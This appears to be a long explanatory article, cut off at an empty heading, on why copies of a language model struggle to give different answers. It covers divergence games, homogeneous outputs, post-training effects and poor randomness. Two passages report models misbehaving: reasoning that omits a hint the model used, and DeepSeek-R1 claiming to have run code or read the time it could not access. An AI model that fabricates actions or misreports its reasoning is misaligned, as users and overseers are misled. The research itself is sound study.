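The experiment compares 50 runs of one model with about 100 different people, who have different memories, tastes and ages. The human equivalent of 50 runs would be to ask one person the same question 50 times and erase their memory after each answer. Nobody knows how often such a person would repeat themselves. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a model is worse than an individual person at working out how to differ, because the people already differed from one another.

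Pairs of different models are more comparable to pairs of different people than pairs of copies are. With this comparison, the gap in the divergence arm shrinks from 23 percentage points to 5. The gap in the picking arm remains wide, at 37% for models against 14% for people. However, some of the models are closely related. Three of the DeepSeek models are versions of Llama and Qwen models, and Phi-4 appears both with and without reasoning training. A more varied set of models might have agreed less.

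The people were a fairly uniform group too. The researchers recruited only in the United States because a shared culture may help people coordinate. People from around the world would probably have agreed less often, making them worse at matching and better at differing.

The figure for copies is still the relevant one for someone who plans to run many copies of one model, whatever the reason for it. Giving the copies different identities also doesn't seem to be enough to close the gap with humans. When Ballestero's team asked the models to answer as people with the ages, jobs and backgrounds of the human participants, humans were still significantly better at giving different answers.

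GPT-4o's results suggest that the instruction to think thoroughly, which the picking prompt lacked, does not fully explain the difference between picking and the two games. GPT-4o wrote only two sentences of reasoning in about 1,800 answers across the three arms, yet its agreement rate was 54% for picking, 74% for coordination and 39% for divergence. Something other than longer written reasoning must have changed its answers, most likely the stated goal. For models that did reason at length, the experiment cannot separate the effect of the goal from that of the instruction. An extra picking arm with the same instruction would have made this possible.

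People played for money, while the models only read about a reward. But the human stakes were small, because each of the twelve questions had a one in twelve chance of deciding a $1 bonus. The models' answers changed a great deal between the coordination and divergence arms even without payment, so most of the models took the goal into account. The experiment did not test whether they would differ more often if the prompt described serious consequences for matching answers.

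The study also used only twelve topics, so the averages depend on which ones the researchers chose. Based on the most common answers, two people trying to match succeeded about 71% of the time on flowers but only about 14% of the time on athletes. A different set could easily move the averages by several points, but it would be less likely to reverse the main result, because the gap between copies and people is so large in the picking and divergence arms.

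The team collected the answers in November 2025, and some of the models have since been retired. Anthropic stopped offering Claude 3.5 Haiku on its own platforms after 19 February 2026 and Claude Sonnet 4 after 15 June, according to its *Model deprecations* page. The company acknowledges there that retiring models takes them away from researchers running comparative studies. OpenAI removed GPT-4o and o4-mini from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, though developers could still use them at that point, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). Researchers can still download and run the open models in the experiment, such as Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3.

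The percentages in this experiment therefore describe models that most people no longer use. The general pattern may be more durable, since *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) also found that copies do well in games that reward matching and poorly in games that require different actions.

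## Why are the answers so similar before any reward is offered?

Two copies of a model give similar answers because they draw from the same probability distribution, and training has put most of the probability on a few answers. Different models have different distributions, but developers train them on much of the same text with similar methods, so their most likely answers are often the same.

A model can agree with its copies without agreeing with other models. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026), Fortier, Chen and West had three models complete a metaphor about time. Llama 3.1 compared time to a river 87% of the time, while OLMo 3 and Qwen3 compared it to a thief 85% and 76% of the time. Two runs of Llama would therefore both choose the river about 76% of the time. OLMo and Qwen would match about 65% of the time, but Llama and OLMo would match at most 24% of the time. All three models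 most often compared doubt to a shadow.

### How similar are answers to open-ended questions?

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) ran the largest study of both kinds of similarity, *Artificial Hivemind*. They took 100 open-ended requests that people had sent to a chatbot, such as a request for a motto, and collected 50 answers to each request from each of more than 70 models. They report results for 25 of the models in detail.

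Longer answers rarely match word for word, so the researchers used software that turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts that have similar meanings. They scored each pair of answers by the cosine of the angle between their lists, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction. Answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. When one model answered the same request repeatedly, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of the model and request combinations. Answers from different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair of models. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from rival developers, both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a range of phone cases.

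Newer models are about as repetitive. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues asked 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for metaphors on twelve topics. The average similarity between answers from the same model was 0.805. Of the 750 answers about time, 80.5% used a river metaphor. Among the 617 that offered only one metaphor, 85% did, so two of these drawn at random would both use a river 72% of the time.

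Jiang's team reported that metaphors about time fell into two main groups, rivers and weavers. Schaeffer's team went through 2,150 of the original answers and found that 90% used a river and only 3% used weaving. The answers therefore had one main group rather than two, and were no more varied than Jiang's team had reported.

A river is also one of the oldest human metaphors for time, and neither team collected a usable set of human answers. Schaeffer's team abandoned a small pilot because they suspected that most of the submissions came from chatbots.

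Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave three creativity tests to 102 people and to seven models from seven developers. In one test, respondents list creative uses for a common object, such as a fork. In another, they write a chain of words, each the first that comes to mind after the previous one. In the third, they list ten words that are as unrelated as possible. The table shows the average distance between two respondents' answers, where 0 means the answers have the same meaning and larger numbers mean they differ more.

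| Test | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Uses for an object | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Word chain | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Ten unrelated words | 0.665 | 0.819 |

Individually, the models' answers scored slightly higher than people's for originality on two of the tests and slightly lower on the word chain, but the models were original in similar ways. Shared habits of phrasing explain part of the gap on the first test, because it narrowed to 0.708 against 0.850 when the researchers counted only one-word uses.

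Models from the same developer were only slightly more similar than unrelated ones. Five Llama models had an average distance of 0.441, compared with 0.445 for the seven unrelated models. The comparison is small, but it suggests that most of the similarity comes from something the whole industry has in common.

### What models learn from text

Training begins with predicting text, much of it from the web. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) lists several things that developers have in common at this stage, including large text collections such as Common Crawl, similar model designs and the goal of predicting the next word. If people write about Paris more than Lima, any model that predicts their writing well will tend to make Paris the more likely answer.

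A model that has been through only this stage is called a base model. Developers then post-train it to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) compared Llama 3.1 base models with four post-trained versions of each.

When asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, the base models gave 7 slightly more often than any other number. The post-trained versions gave it far more often, and Meta's own version gave it most of the time. People also favor 7 when asked for a random number, so the models probably picked up a mild preference from human text, which post-training then magnified. The number 7 was also the most common answer in the picking arm of Ballestero's experiment.

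West and Potts also had the models play hide-and-seek with seven hiding places, against a seeker that knew how likely the model was to choose each place and always searched the most likely one. A player who hid at random would be found 14% of the time. The seeker found the smaller base model 33% of the time and its post-trained versions between 57% and 78% of the time. It found the larger base model 25% of the time and its post-trained versions between 47% and 69% of the time.

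Post-training may not fully explain these results, because a base model can already have a preference that a few words bring out. In Fortier's experiments, three base models completed metaphors about time. When the prompt was only the start of a metaphor, Llama compared time to anything from a rubber band to a worm. When the researchers put "Sure! Happy to help." in front, as a chatbot might, 87% of the answers compared time to a river.

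The similarity could still have come indirectly from chatbots, because the web now contains a lot of text written by them. Fortier and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 needed less prompting to converge because its training text had more examples of this kind.

The researchers also tried to change the favorite metaphors of a base model, Llama, by training it on about 1,000 examples of instructions and answers, including 30 metaphors on other topics. Adding one example that used the model's existing favorite for a topic raised that favorite to between 48% and 92% of its answers. Adding one that compared time to a sandwich had no such effect, and the model still compared time to a river in 48% of its answers.

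The experiment shows that post-training strengthens an existing favorite much more easily than it creates a new one. The researchers conclude that this kind of training can reveal and amplify convergence but not introduce it. That is too strong, because the model did learn an implausible metaphor for time when the training set contained five to seven copies of it, less than 1% of the examples.

### How post-training narrows the answers

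Post-training usually has several stages. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate example answers. In preference optimization, it learns from pairs of answers where a person or another model has marked the better one. Many developers then add reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers, often ones that a program can check.

One proposed cause of the narrowing is that human raters like typical text. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) describes a finding by Zhang and colleagues that, among equally correct answers, raters tend to favor the ones a base model is more likely to produce.

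A small preference of this kind can have a large effect. Preference training typically balances the reward for an answer against a penalty for moving away from the model's starting probabilities. The best balance gives answer *i* a probability proportional to

*p*ᵢ × exp(*r*ᵢ / *β*),

where *p*ᵢ is its starting probability, *r*ᵢ is the reward and *β* is the strength of the penalty. Suppose that raters like all the answers equally except for a bonus of *α* log *p*ᵢ for being typical. The new probability is then proportional to *p*ᵢ raised to the power 1 + *α*/*β*.

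This has the same effect as lowering the temperature, except that it is built into the model. Setting *α* equal to *β* is equivalent to halving the temperature, which raised Paris from 60% to 78% in the earlier example of three cities. This happens even if no rater thinks Paris is a better answer than Lima. Collecting more ratings wouldn't help, because the model would only learn the raters' bias more accurately.

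But raters can't directly explain narrowing that happens before preference optimization. Fortier's team used the requests from Jiang's study to measure four models after each training stage, and found that most of the convergence had happened by the end of supervised fine-tuning. By contrast, *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity and preference optimization reduced it.

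The training data may explain the disagreement. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), Karouzos, Tan and Aletras followed three versions of the open model Olmo 3 that share a base model. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt across 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

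| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference optimization | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

Think, the version that reasons before answering, learned in the first stage from about 2.3 million answers written by two other models. Instruct learned from a wider range of sources and lost more of its diversity later. The comparison is imperfect because Instruct's fine-tuning started from the fine-tuned Think model, but it shows that models don't always lose most of their diversity at the same stage. It also suggests that raters' tastes can enter early, because a model that imitates another model's answers can inherit the preferences that model learned.

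A base model's answers to a math problem vary partly because many of them are wrong, so losing some of that diversity does no harm. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, just 38% of the drop in diversity remained on one programming test, but 83% remained on a test of following instructions. The loss of wrong answers can't explain the drop when models are asked to name a city, because nearly every answer is valid.

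### The lighthouse keeper

Models share some favorites that are rare in human writing. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026), Hamilton and Mimno collected 20,000 stories from four recent models, made by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI, using prompts such as "Write a story." At least one of the same 11 words appeared in 88.3% of the stories. Over half mentioned a lighthouse, and 26.5% had a character called Elias.

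The name Elias was about 900 times as common in these stories as in contemporary novels. It was also rare in the web text used to train OLMo 3, the only one of the four models whose training data is public. Hamilton and Mimno found the 11 words in about 4% of the stories in OLMo's post-training data. The share rose from 3.0% in the supervised fine-tuning data to 8.0% in preference optimization and 10.9% in reinforcement learning.

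So a model can give an answer often even if that answer wasn't common in the training text. Hamilton and Mimno suspect that post-training steers models away from stories with copyrighted characters or adult content, which were common in the data, and leaves harmless ones about lighthouse keepers, but they did not test this. They also think the other developers probably used similar preference data, which would explain why four companies' models write about the same man, but nobody outside those companies can check.

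### How much agreement is too much?

Saying that models agree too much requires a baseline for how much they should agree. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that this baseline depends on the researcher's choices, and that other reasonable choices can make the excess agreement almost disappear.

Suppose that two models each get half the questions on a test right. If their results were unrelated, they would both be right or both be wrong on 50% of the questions. Now suppose that half the questions are easy, so that each model gets 90% of them right, and half are hard, so that each gets 10% right. Even if chance alone decides which questions each model misses within each half, their results will coincide on

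0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%

of the questions. Compared with the first baseline, the models agree 32 percentage points too often. Compared with the second, which takes difficulty into account, they don't agree too often at all.

The second baseline isn't necessarily better, because researchers usually estimate difficulty from the models' own results. Both models may have learned from the same faulty textbook, and the questions that seem hard may be the ones the textbook gets wrong. Comparing only those two models wouldn't reveal the shared flaw, but adding a third that learned from a different book and answered those questions correctly would.

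Jo and colleagues found both effects in real data. Earlier methods had found strong excess agreement among 72 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When Jo and colleagues added question difficulty to the baseline, the excess shrank sharply and became slightly negative for some pairs of models. When they estimated difficulty from OpenAI's models alone, the correlations among those models could not be distinguished from noise. The correlations reappeared as they added other developers' models to the estimate. Similarity is therefore hardest to detect when all the models in the sample are similar.

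They also prove that a flexible enough baseline can explain any pattern of agreement. Copies of a single model are an extreme case. Their answers are statistically independent once the model and the prompt are fixed, so a baseline that includes the model's own probabilities leaves no excess agreement, even though the copies will still name the same city.

The critique most weakens claims that models agree more than independent models would, including those in much of the research on whether models make the same mistakes. It doesn't show that those claims are false. In a second dataset of 451 mostly open models, Jo and colleagues found groups of models that matched their developers rather than their strengths, and they conclude that some monoculture was present.

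*Artificial Hivemind* has a related problem. It compares its similarity scores only with those of answers to different requests, which Jiang and colleagues acknowledge is not a matched baseline. Schaeffer's team measured pairs of answers that gave different ideas in response to the same request, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8. The pairs in Jiang's study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, but much less than the comparison with different requests suggests.

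Ballestero's results are less exposed to these criticisms. The agreement rate only counts matching answers, so it needs no model of independence. The comparison with people used the same questions for both groups, so if a question has one very obvious answer, it is obvious to both. As Jo's team point out, a human baseline still requires choosing which people to ask.

The comparison between arms is even safer, because the goal changes while the models, topics and method of counting matches stay the same. If Paris is a popular answer for reasons unrelated to monoculture, it is popular in all three arms.

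Whether copies or people look more responsive to the goal depends on whether we measure the drop in agreement in percentage points or in proportion to its starting level. Between the picking and divergence arms, agreement fell by 31 percentage points among copies and 10 among people, but the proportional drop was larger among people.

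## Do models understand that they should differ?

Most models in the experiment seem to have understood that they should differ. When the goal was to differ, they wrote about avoiding popular answers and usually gave less popular ones. Copies of the same model still gave matching answers because they tended to replace the obvious answer with the same unusual one.

### Could they think of enough answers?

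A model that could name only a few cities would often repeat itself, however well it understood the game. To check for this, Ballestero and colleagues asked the models to list 100 valid answers on each topic, or every possible answer for letters and months. They made each request 50 times and report results for 14 models.

The models could list many valid answers. Excluding letters and months, the average list had at least 90 valid answers in 118 of the 140 combinations of model and topic. The shortest lists came from DeepSeek Qwen 14B, which averaged 57 athletes, but two players choosing uniformly among 57 athletes would still match less than 2% of the time. Gemma 3, whose copies agreed 93% of the time when told to differ, listed 99.9 valid cities on average.

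Writing a list is easier than thinking of one unusual answer, because the model can avoid the cities it has already written. A copy that has to name a single city has no earlier answers to avoid. The test therefore rules out a lack of knowledge, but the models could still choose the same few items every time. Copies agreed much less often when the researchers told them to draw an answer at random from their own lists than they did in the divergence arm.

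### What the models wrote

The models may have known plenty of answers but misunderstood the goal. To check this, Ballestero's team analyzed the reasoning the models wrote before answering, or a summary of it when the developer provides only a summary.

The models wrote the most when they had to differ. DeepSeek-R1 averaged about 11 sentences per answer when picking, 68 when trying to match and 179 when trying to differ. People also took longest when trying to differ, at nearly five minutes, compared with just under four in the other two conditions.

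The researchers collected sentences containing words such as "popular", "rare" or "random". Software turned each sentence into a list of 3,072 numbers representing its meaning and compared it with six reference points, which stood for choosing or avoiding salient, obscure or random answers. Each reference point was the average of six example sentences, such as "The best strategy is to choose something rare." Most of the models' sentences favored salient answers in the picking and coordination arms, while most were about obscurity in the divergence arm.

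This method has some weaknesses. One of the example sentences for avoiding obscure answers differs from the sentence above only in using "avoid" instead of "choose", so the software may sometimes confuse the two. Wordy models also have more influence if every sentence counts equally. Phi-4 Reasoning and DeepSeek-R1 wrote half of the sentences in the divergence arm.

The researchers also had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classify the main strategy of each text as a whole into one of eight categories. They gave it the topic but didn't tell it which model had written the text or which arm the text came from. In the picking arm, it usually found either no strategy or a choice of whatever came to mind first. In the coordination arm, it mostly found secondary or Schelling salience.

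In the divergence arm, the judge mostly found obscurity and "higher-order obscurity", which means avoiding the answers that another player looking for something obscure would choose. The researchers gave the judge phrases such as "uncommon, but not too rare" as signs of higher-order obscurity.

The share of texts with strategic reasoning of this kind was 68 percentage points higher in the divergence arm than in the picking arm, while agreement was only 31 points lower. Ballestero and colleagues conclude that the models' reasoning changed more than their choices did. But the two numbers measure different things. If every copy decided to pick an obscure letter and then picked Q, their reasoning would have changed completely and they would still agree every time. Part of the 68-point difference must also come from the prompts, since the picking prompt mentions no other player to strategize about.

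### Does the written reasoning explain the choice?

A model's written reasoning is not a reliable record of what caused its answer. In one common test, researchers put a hint in a question and check whether a model that used the hint mentions it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a study by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models mentioned the hint less than 20% of the time. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites a finding by Boppana and colleagues that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. It also cites evidence that the reasoning tends to be more faithful when a model needs it to do the task. Naming a city takes hardly any reasoning, but working out what another player will avoid might take more.

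*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) argues that a faithful explanation must identify all the important causes of a decision and correctly describe how they fit together. By this standard, "I should choose a rare letter" is incomplete even if true. It explains why the model didn't choose A, but not why it chose Q rather than X, which determines whether two copies choose the same letter.

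Researchers can test whether a model's reasoning affects its answer by changing the reasoning and seeing whether the answer changes too. Ballestero's team cite work by Fish and colleagues that established this causal link in a different setting, but the Ballestero analysis shows only that the reasoning and the answers changed together.

The models' answers are informative even without their reasoning. Most models changed their answers when told to differ, and the new answers were mostly less obvious, as one would expect if the models understood the goal.

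### The same unusual answers

The table shows the most common answers on eight of the twelve topics, with the answers of all 16 models pooled:

| Topic | Models, picking | Models, told to differ | People, told to differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | A, 27.3% | Q, 32.7% | A, 7.3% |
| Month | January, 22.8% | September, 29.8% | February, 16.7% |
| Color | Blue, 77.5% | Teal, 26.5% | Purple, 11.5% |
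| Shape | Triangle, 38.5% | Pentagon, 19.9% | Triangle, 15.8% |
| City | Tokyo, 44.7% | Kyoto and Ulaanbaatar, 16.6% each | Oslo, 3.3% |
| Car manufacturer | Toyota, 92.1% | Volvo, 14.4% | Ford, 11.6% |
| Disease | Diabetes, 29.2% | Whipple's disease, 7.8% | Cancer, 9.5% |
| Character trait | Empathy, 28.4% | Empathy, 19.9% | Honesty, 20.2% |

The models shifted toward unusual answers more than people did. Their most common answer changed between the picking and divergence arms on nine of the twelve topics, while people's changed on only five. People who had to differ still named Ford, cancer and roses more than anything else in those categories. This did them little harm, because few people gave any one answer. An answer works in a divergence game if the other player is unlikely to give it, even if it is well known.

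On letters, moving away from the obvious answer, A, did not reduce matching across the pool of models. Q's share of answers rose from 9.7% in the picking arm to 32.7% in the divergence arm, where the models had to differ. Based on the most common answers, two answers drawn from all the models' responses would match about 14% of the time in the picking arm and about 16% in the divergence arm. People told to differ would match on letters about 5% of the time. On months, the models' rate was about 16% in both arms. On colors, it fell from about 61% to about 12%, because so many of the models had chosen blue in the picking arm.

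These rates pool answers from all the models. Two copies of the same model give the same answer more often than this on average, because the most common answers vary from model to model.

People can also converge on an option because it seems unlikely, at least when they choose from a short list. In Heath and colleagues' experiment, participants who only had to differ favored James Buchanan among the presidents, and 44% of them picked 261 from a list of six numbers.

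### The regress of avoidance

Suppose A is the obvious letter. A player who expects the partner to choose A might choose Q instead. But the partner can reason the same way, so the player should avoid Q too and perhaps choose K. The partner can also arrive at K, and if both players are avoiding A, A is a good choice again. Thinking further ahead never produces a safe choice, because the partner can always think equally far ahead.

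Economists describe this kind of reasoning with level-*k* models. A level-0 player doesn't think strategically and tends to choose whatever stands out. A level-1 player chooses the best response to level 0, a level-2 player the best response to level 1, and so on. Players at different levels may choose different options even if the same option stands out to them.

Copies that stop at the same level of reasoning don't have to choose the same letter, though. Avoiding A leaves 25 letters, all equally good against a partner who chooses A. Two players who each picked one of the 25 at random would match only 4% of the time. The copies match more often because, after reasoning strategically, they choose among the remaining letters with the same preferences.

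Copies may also vary less than people in how deeply they reason. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) describes language models as staying at one level of reasoning throughout a repeated game, in contrast to the changing levels expected of people. This concerns one agent over many rounds, so it doesn't show that separate copies always reason to the same depth. If they do, depth of reasoning can't help them choose differently from one another.

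### How people play hide-and-seek

People run into the same regress. *Fatal Attraction* (Crawford and Iriberri, 2007) reanalyzed experiments by Rubinstein, Tversky and Heller in which one player hid a prize in one of four boxes, labeled A, B, A and A, and another player could open only one. The B stands out because of its label and the end boxes because of their position, so the third box, or "central A", is the least noticeable.

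A hider who chose at random would lose 25% of the time, but 40% of hiders chose central A and 45% of seekers looked there. At these rates, seekers would find the prize 32% of the time. A divergence game is like hide-and-seek with two hiders, and a random pair of these hiders would also have chosen the same box 32% of the time.

Crawford and Iriberri explain the pattern by assuming that people reason to different depths. A level-1 hider avoids the boxes that stand out and chooses central A. A level-2 seeker anticipates this and looks there, so a level-3 hider puts the prize somewhere else. Their model fits the data best with 19% of players at level 1, 32% at level 2, 24% at level 3 and 25% at level 4. A level 5 would add little, because those players would choose the same boxes as level 1.

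The paper opens with a comment on the poisoning of Viktor Yushchenko, then a Ukrainian presidential candidate. The commenter argued that a government wanting to kill an opponent wouldn't do it at a meeting with government officials. A game theorist would reply that if investigators think that way, a government would choose such a meeting.

The closest human counterpart to the divergence arm is an experiment in *How Portable Is Level-0 Behavior?* by Hargreaves Heap, Rojo Arjona and Sugden (2014). They showed pairs of students a row of four or eight boxes with one odd one out, such as "love" next to "hate", "detest" and "dislike". When the students had to match, 79% chose the odd box in rows of four and 76% in rows of eight. When they had to differ, 23% and 15% chose it, close to the 25% and 12.5% expected from random choice. They found no systematic preference among the other boxes. At these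 average rates, two students would choose the same box about as often as two players choosing at random, though students may have had preferences in particular rows that the averages don't show.

These results also cast doubt on the level-*k* explanation. Hargreaves Heap and colleagues reasoned that if the same options stand out to level-0 players in every game, then hiders, seekers and people trying to differ should together choose the odd box at least a third of the time. They chose it 22% of the time in rows of four and 16% in rows of eight. Crawford replied in *"Fatal Attraction" and Level-k Thinking in Games with Non-neutral Frames* (2018) that even naive players can tell a matching game from the others, so there is no reason to expect level-0 players to behave the same way in all of them. He also stressed that the hide-and-seek pattern depends on a mix of levels.

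In *The lottery player's fallacy*, Wolff (2021) found that people's choices in these games closely resemble their bets in lotteries. Wolff suggests that many people begin to reason strategically, notice that this rules out none of the options, and then just bet on one.

This seems a plausible description of what the models do too, except that copies favor the same bets. Realizing that they are stuck may not help them. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025), groups of ten agents played a number-guessing game, and agents often wrote that the group was "oscillating" but still couldn't stop it. The study concludes that a reasoning error did not cause the oscillation.

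### Does it help to know that the partner is a copy?

In the main experiment, the prompt described the partner as "another LLM". Ballestero's team also tried telling the models that the partner was "another person", or another person using "an identical copy of you". The table shows how each description changed the agreement rate between copies, in percentage points:

| Partner | Coordination | Divergence |
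|---|---|---|
| Person using an identical copy | +1.7 | −2.0 |
| Person | +0.9 | +1.2 |

None of these effects was statistically significant, and the estimates are somewhat uncertain. In the divergence arm, for example, the results when the partner was a copy are compatible with anything from a fall of about 7 points to a rise of about 3.

The models' reasoning changed when they were told about a copy. In the divergence arm, they wrote 36% more and discussed randomizing more often. In the coordination arm, they relied less on guessing what would come to the partner's mind and more on finding an answer that stood out as a solution.

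The average also hides a difference between types of model. The five non-reasoning models became significantly better at differing when told that the partner was a copy. The average gain across all 16 models was only 2 points, so if those five gained more than about 6 points on average, the reasoning models must have become slightly worse on average.

It isn't clear why the non-reasoning models improved. Llama 3.3 and Phi-4 wrote about twice as much as before, and Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote six times as much. The extra text may have helped more than the information itself, by giving the copies more chances to diverge. Copies of these models had also collided more often to begin with, so they had more room to improve.

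A model that knows its partner is a copy can match it by choosing any answer it would be sure to choose again. But in a divergence game, any reasoning that always leads to one answer will fail. Suppose a copy decides to take Kyoto and leave Ulaanbaatar to its partner. The partner makes the same decision, so both name Kyoto. They agree on how to divide the cities, but neither can tell which player it is.

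Predicting the partner doesn't solve this. Yuan and colleagues point out that when several targets are equally salient, an agent predicting an identical agent only reproduces its own uncertainty about which to choose. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* likewise concludes that knowing the partner is the same model gives an agent no way to break the symmetry.

A copy can correctly infer that it should choose at random. The models told about a copy were therefore right to write more about randomizing, but they still had to make the random choice themselves.

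## Can a language model choose at random?

Language models are poor at choosing at random on their own. When told to pick evenly from a short list, most models heavily favor one or two options, even if their reasoning correctly states that every option should be equally likely. They are much better at turning a random number from an outside source into a choice.

### Sampling is not choosing uniformly

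The software that runs a model draws at random from the model's own probabilities. For a fair coin flip, the model would have to give "heads" and "tails" the same probability. If it gives "heads" a probability of 99.9%, the software will produce heads about 999 times in 1,000.

In *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails*, Van Koevering and Kleinberg (2024) asked several models to flip a coin. Llama 3 answered heads on all 660 flips at temperatures from 0 to 1. At temperature 1.5, it still answered heads 97% of the time when asked for a fair coin, and Llama 3.1 never answered tails.

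Raising the temperature narrows the gap between the probabilities of two options but doesn't close it. A model that picks heads 99.9% of the time at a temperature of 1 would pick it 99% of the time at 1.5 and 97% at 2. Lowering that to 60% would take a temperature of about 17. The software applies the same temperature to every word, so the text becomes nonsense long before that. Van Koevering and Kleinberg stopped at 1.5 because above it they could no longer find a coin flip in the answers.

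People are also bad at choosing at random. More than 80% of the coin-flip sequences they make up begin with heads, so two people would agree on the first flip at least 68% of the time. This suggests that people did well in the divergence arm because they differ from one another, not because they randomize well.

### Knowing the right distribution doesn't help much

In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) asked Google's Gemini models to act as a security agent that inspects one of four servers, A to D. They instructed the models to give each server an equal chance, so that an attacker could not exploit a pattern, and sent the prompt 1,024 times in separate calls.

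Gemini 3.1 Pro inspected server C 70% of the time and B 30%, and hardly ever inspected A or D. Two copies of it would inspect the same server about 58% of the time, compared with 25% if they chose uniformly at random. An attacker who noticed the pattern and attacked the least inspected server would succeed 99.9% of the time, but at most 75% of the time if the model chose uniformly.

The models' reasoning shows that they understood the task. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Flash had to pick a digit from 0 to 9. It wrote that each digit had a one in ten chance, then picked 7 and called the choice random enough.

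### When the reasoning settles the answer

If a model reasons before it answers, the random draw that decides the answer can come well before the final word. Once the reasoning contains "I'll pick 7", the answer will usually be 7. The probability of 7 as the final word would then be near 1, which would not show how likely the model was to settle on 7 in the first place.

Gu and colleagues measured the first choice directly by turning the reasoning off and looking at the probability of each digit. The 7-billion-parameter reasoning version of OLMo 3 gave 69% to the digit 3 and 15% to 7, while its base model gave each digit between 6% and 14%. Two copies of the reasoning version would agree about 51% of the time, and two copies of the base model about 11%, close to the 10% expected from uniform random choice. This fits the evidence that post-training narrows a model's answers.

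Different written reasoning often leads a model to the same few numbers, although reasoning could in principle make the choice more random because each word is chosen partly by chance. Coronado-Blázquez (2025), in *Deterministic or probabilistic?*, read the reasoning that a small version of DeepSeek-R1 produced when asked for a random number. In about 30% of cases, the reasoning discussed using the date or time, which the model had no access to. In one case, the model invented a time of 3:14:23 PM, divided the 23 seconds by 5 and answered with the remainder, 3. In more than 60% of cases, the reasoning suggested running a Python function, and the model often reported a result although it could not run code.

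The reasoning doesn't always determine the answer, either. Coronado-Blázquez found that the number the model seemed to choose in its reasoning often differed from the one it gave. Gu's team saw the same thing when Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that its random number generator had produced a 3 and then answered 8. These mismatches add some variety, but nothing ensures that the answers are spread evenly.

### Larger tests

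When Gu and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro for 1,024 random digits in separate calls, a goodness-of-fit test put the chance of a fair generator producing such uneven results below 1 in 10³⁰⁰. Raising the temperature as high as 10 did not fix the problem in the Qwen3 models they tried. The order of the options also affected the models' choices. Models choosing among left, right, up, down and fire favored "up", but when the list began with "up" and "down", they favored "left" and "right".

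*Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (Zhao, Du and Wang, 2026) tested how well 11 models sample from 15 distributions, including a weighted coin and the bell curve. When each of the 1,000 numbers per distribution came from a separate call, 10 of the 11 models failed on all 15. When the models wrote all 1,000 numbers in one response, the median model passed 7% of the tests and the best passed 40%.

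Writing many numbers together helps because the model can see which ones it has already used. Copies in a divergence game don't have this advantage. Having each copy write a long list and use the first item wouldn't help either, because when Gu's team repeated the exercise, the first numbers of the lists were also biased.

*UnpredictaBench* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test. It has 448 problems, such as giving a possible number of faulty parts in an inspection when each part has a known chance of failing. Each model answers each problem 100 times in separate calls, and passes if a statistical test can't clearly tell its answers from the true distribution. An ordinary Python random number generator passes every time.

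| Model | Problems passed |
|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 Super 120B | 33% |
| GPT-4o | 24% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5% |

Newer models did not necessarily score higher, as the two GPT models show. These scores were measured with reasoning turned off. Turning it on raised four models' scores on the text and code problems by at most 3.5 percentage points. Temperature had a larger effect. Nemotron passed about 40% of those problems at a temperature of 1.2, but only 5% at 0.1.

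All these tests are stricter than a divergence game. A model that chose evenly among only 50 of the numbers from 1 to 100 would fail a test of uniformity, yet two copies of it would pick the same number only 2% of the time. Failing such a test is a problem for divergence only when a few answers have much of the probability, as they did with the four servers.

### Deciding to randomize

A model also has to recognize that it should randomize. Yang (2025), in *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?*, separated this decision from the ability to carry it out. In Yang's game, two players each have seven horses of different speeds. In each round, each player picks a horse they haven't used yet, and the faster horse earns its player a point. Choosing uniformly at random among the remaining horses is an equilibrium strategy. Before each round, the software privately gave each model a randomly chosen horse,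 which it could use or ignore, so no model had to produce randomness itself.

Yang tried three prompts on five models. One included the story of a famous Chinese horse race and encouraged clever tactics, one gave only the rules, and one stated that random choice was the equilibrium. The weaker models mostly ignored the random suggestions under every prompt, and one kept sending out its fastest horse early. The stronger models, such as GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, used the suggestions more when the prompt named the equilibrium, particularly against each other. They relied on their own tactics against weaker opponents, which makes sense when the opponent is predictable.

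The comparison is rough because each pair of models played only ten tournaments per prompt, but it shows that a model can fail to randomize even when given a perfect source of randomness. The same may have happened in Ballestero's divergence arm, where the models wrote mostly about obscure answers and much less about random ones.

### How much of the problem is a lack of randomness?

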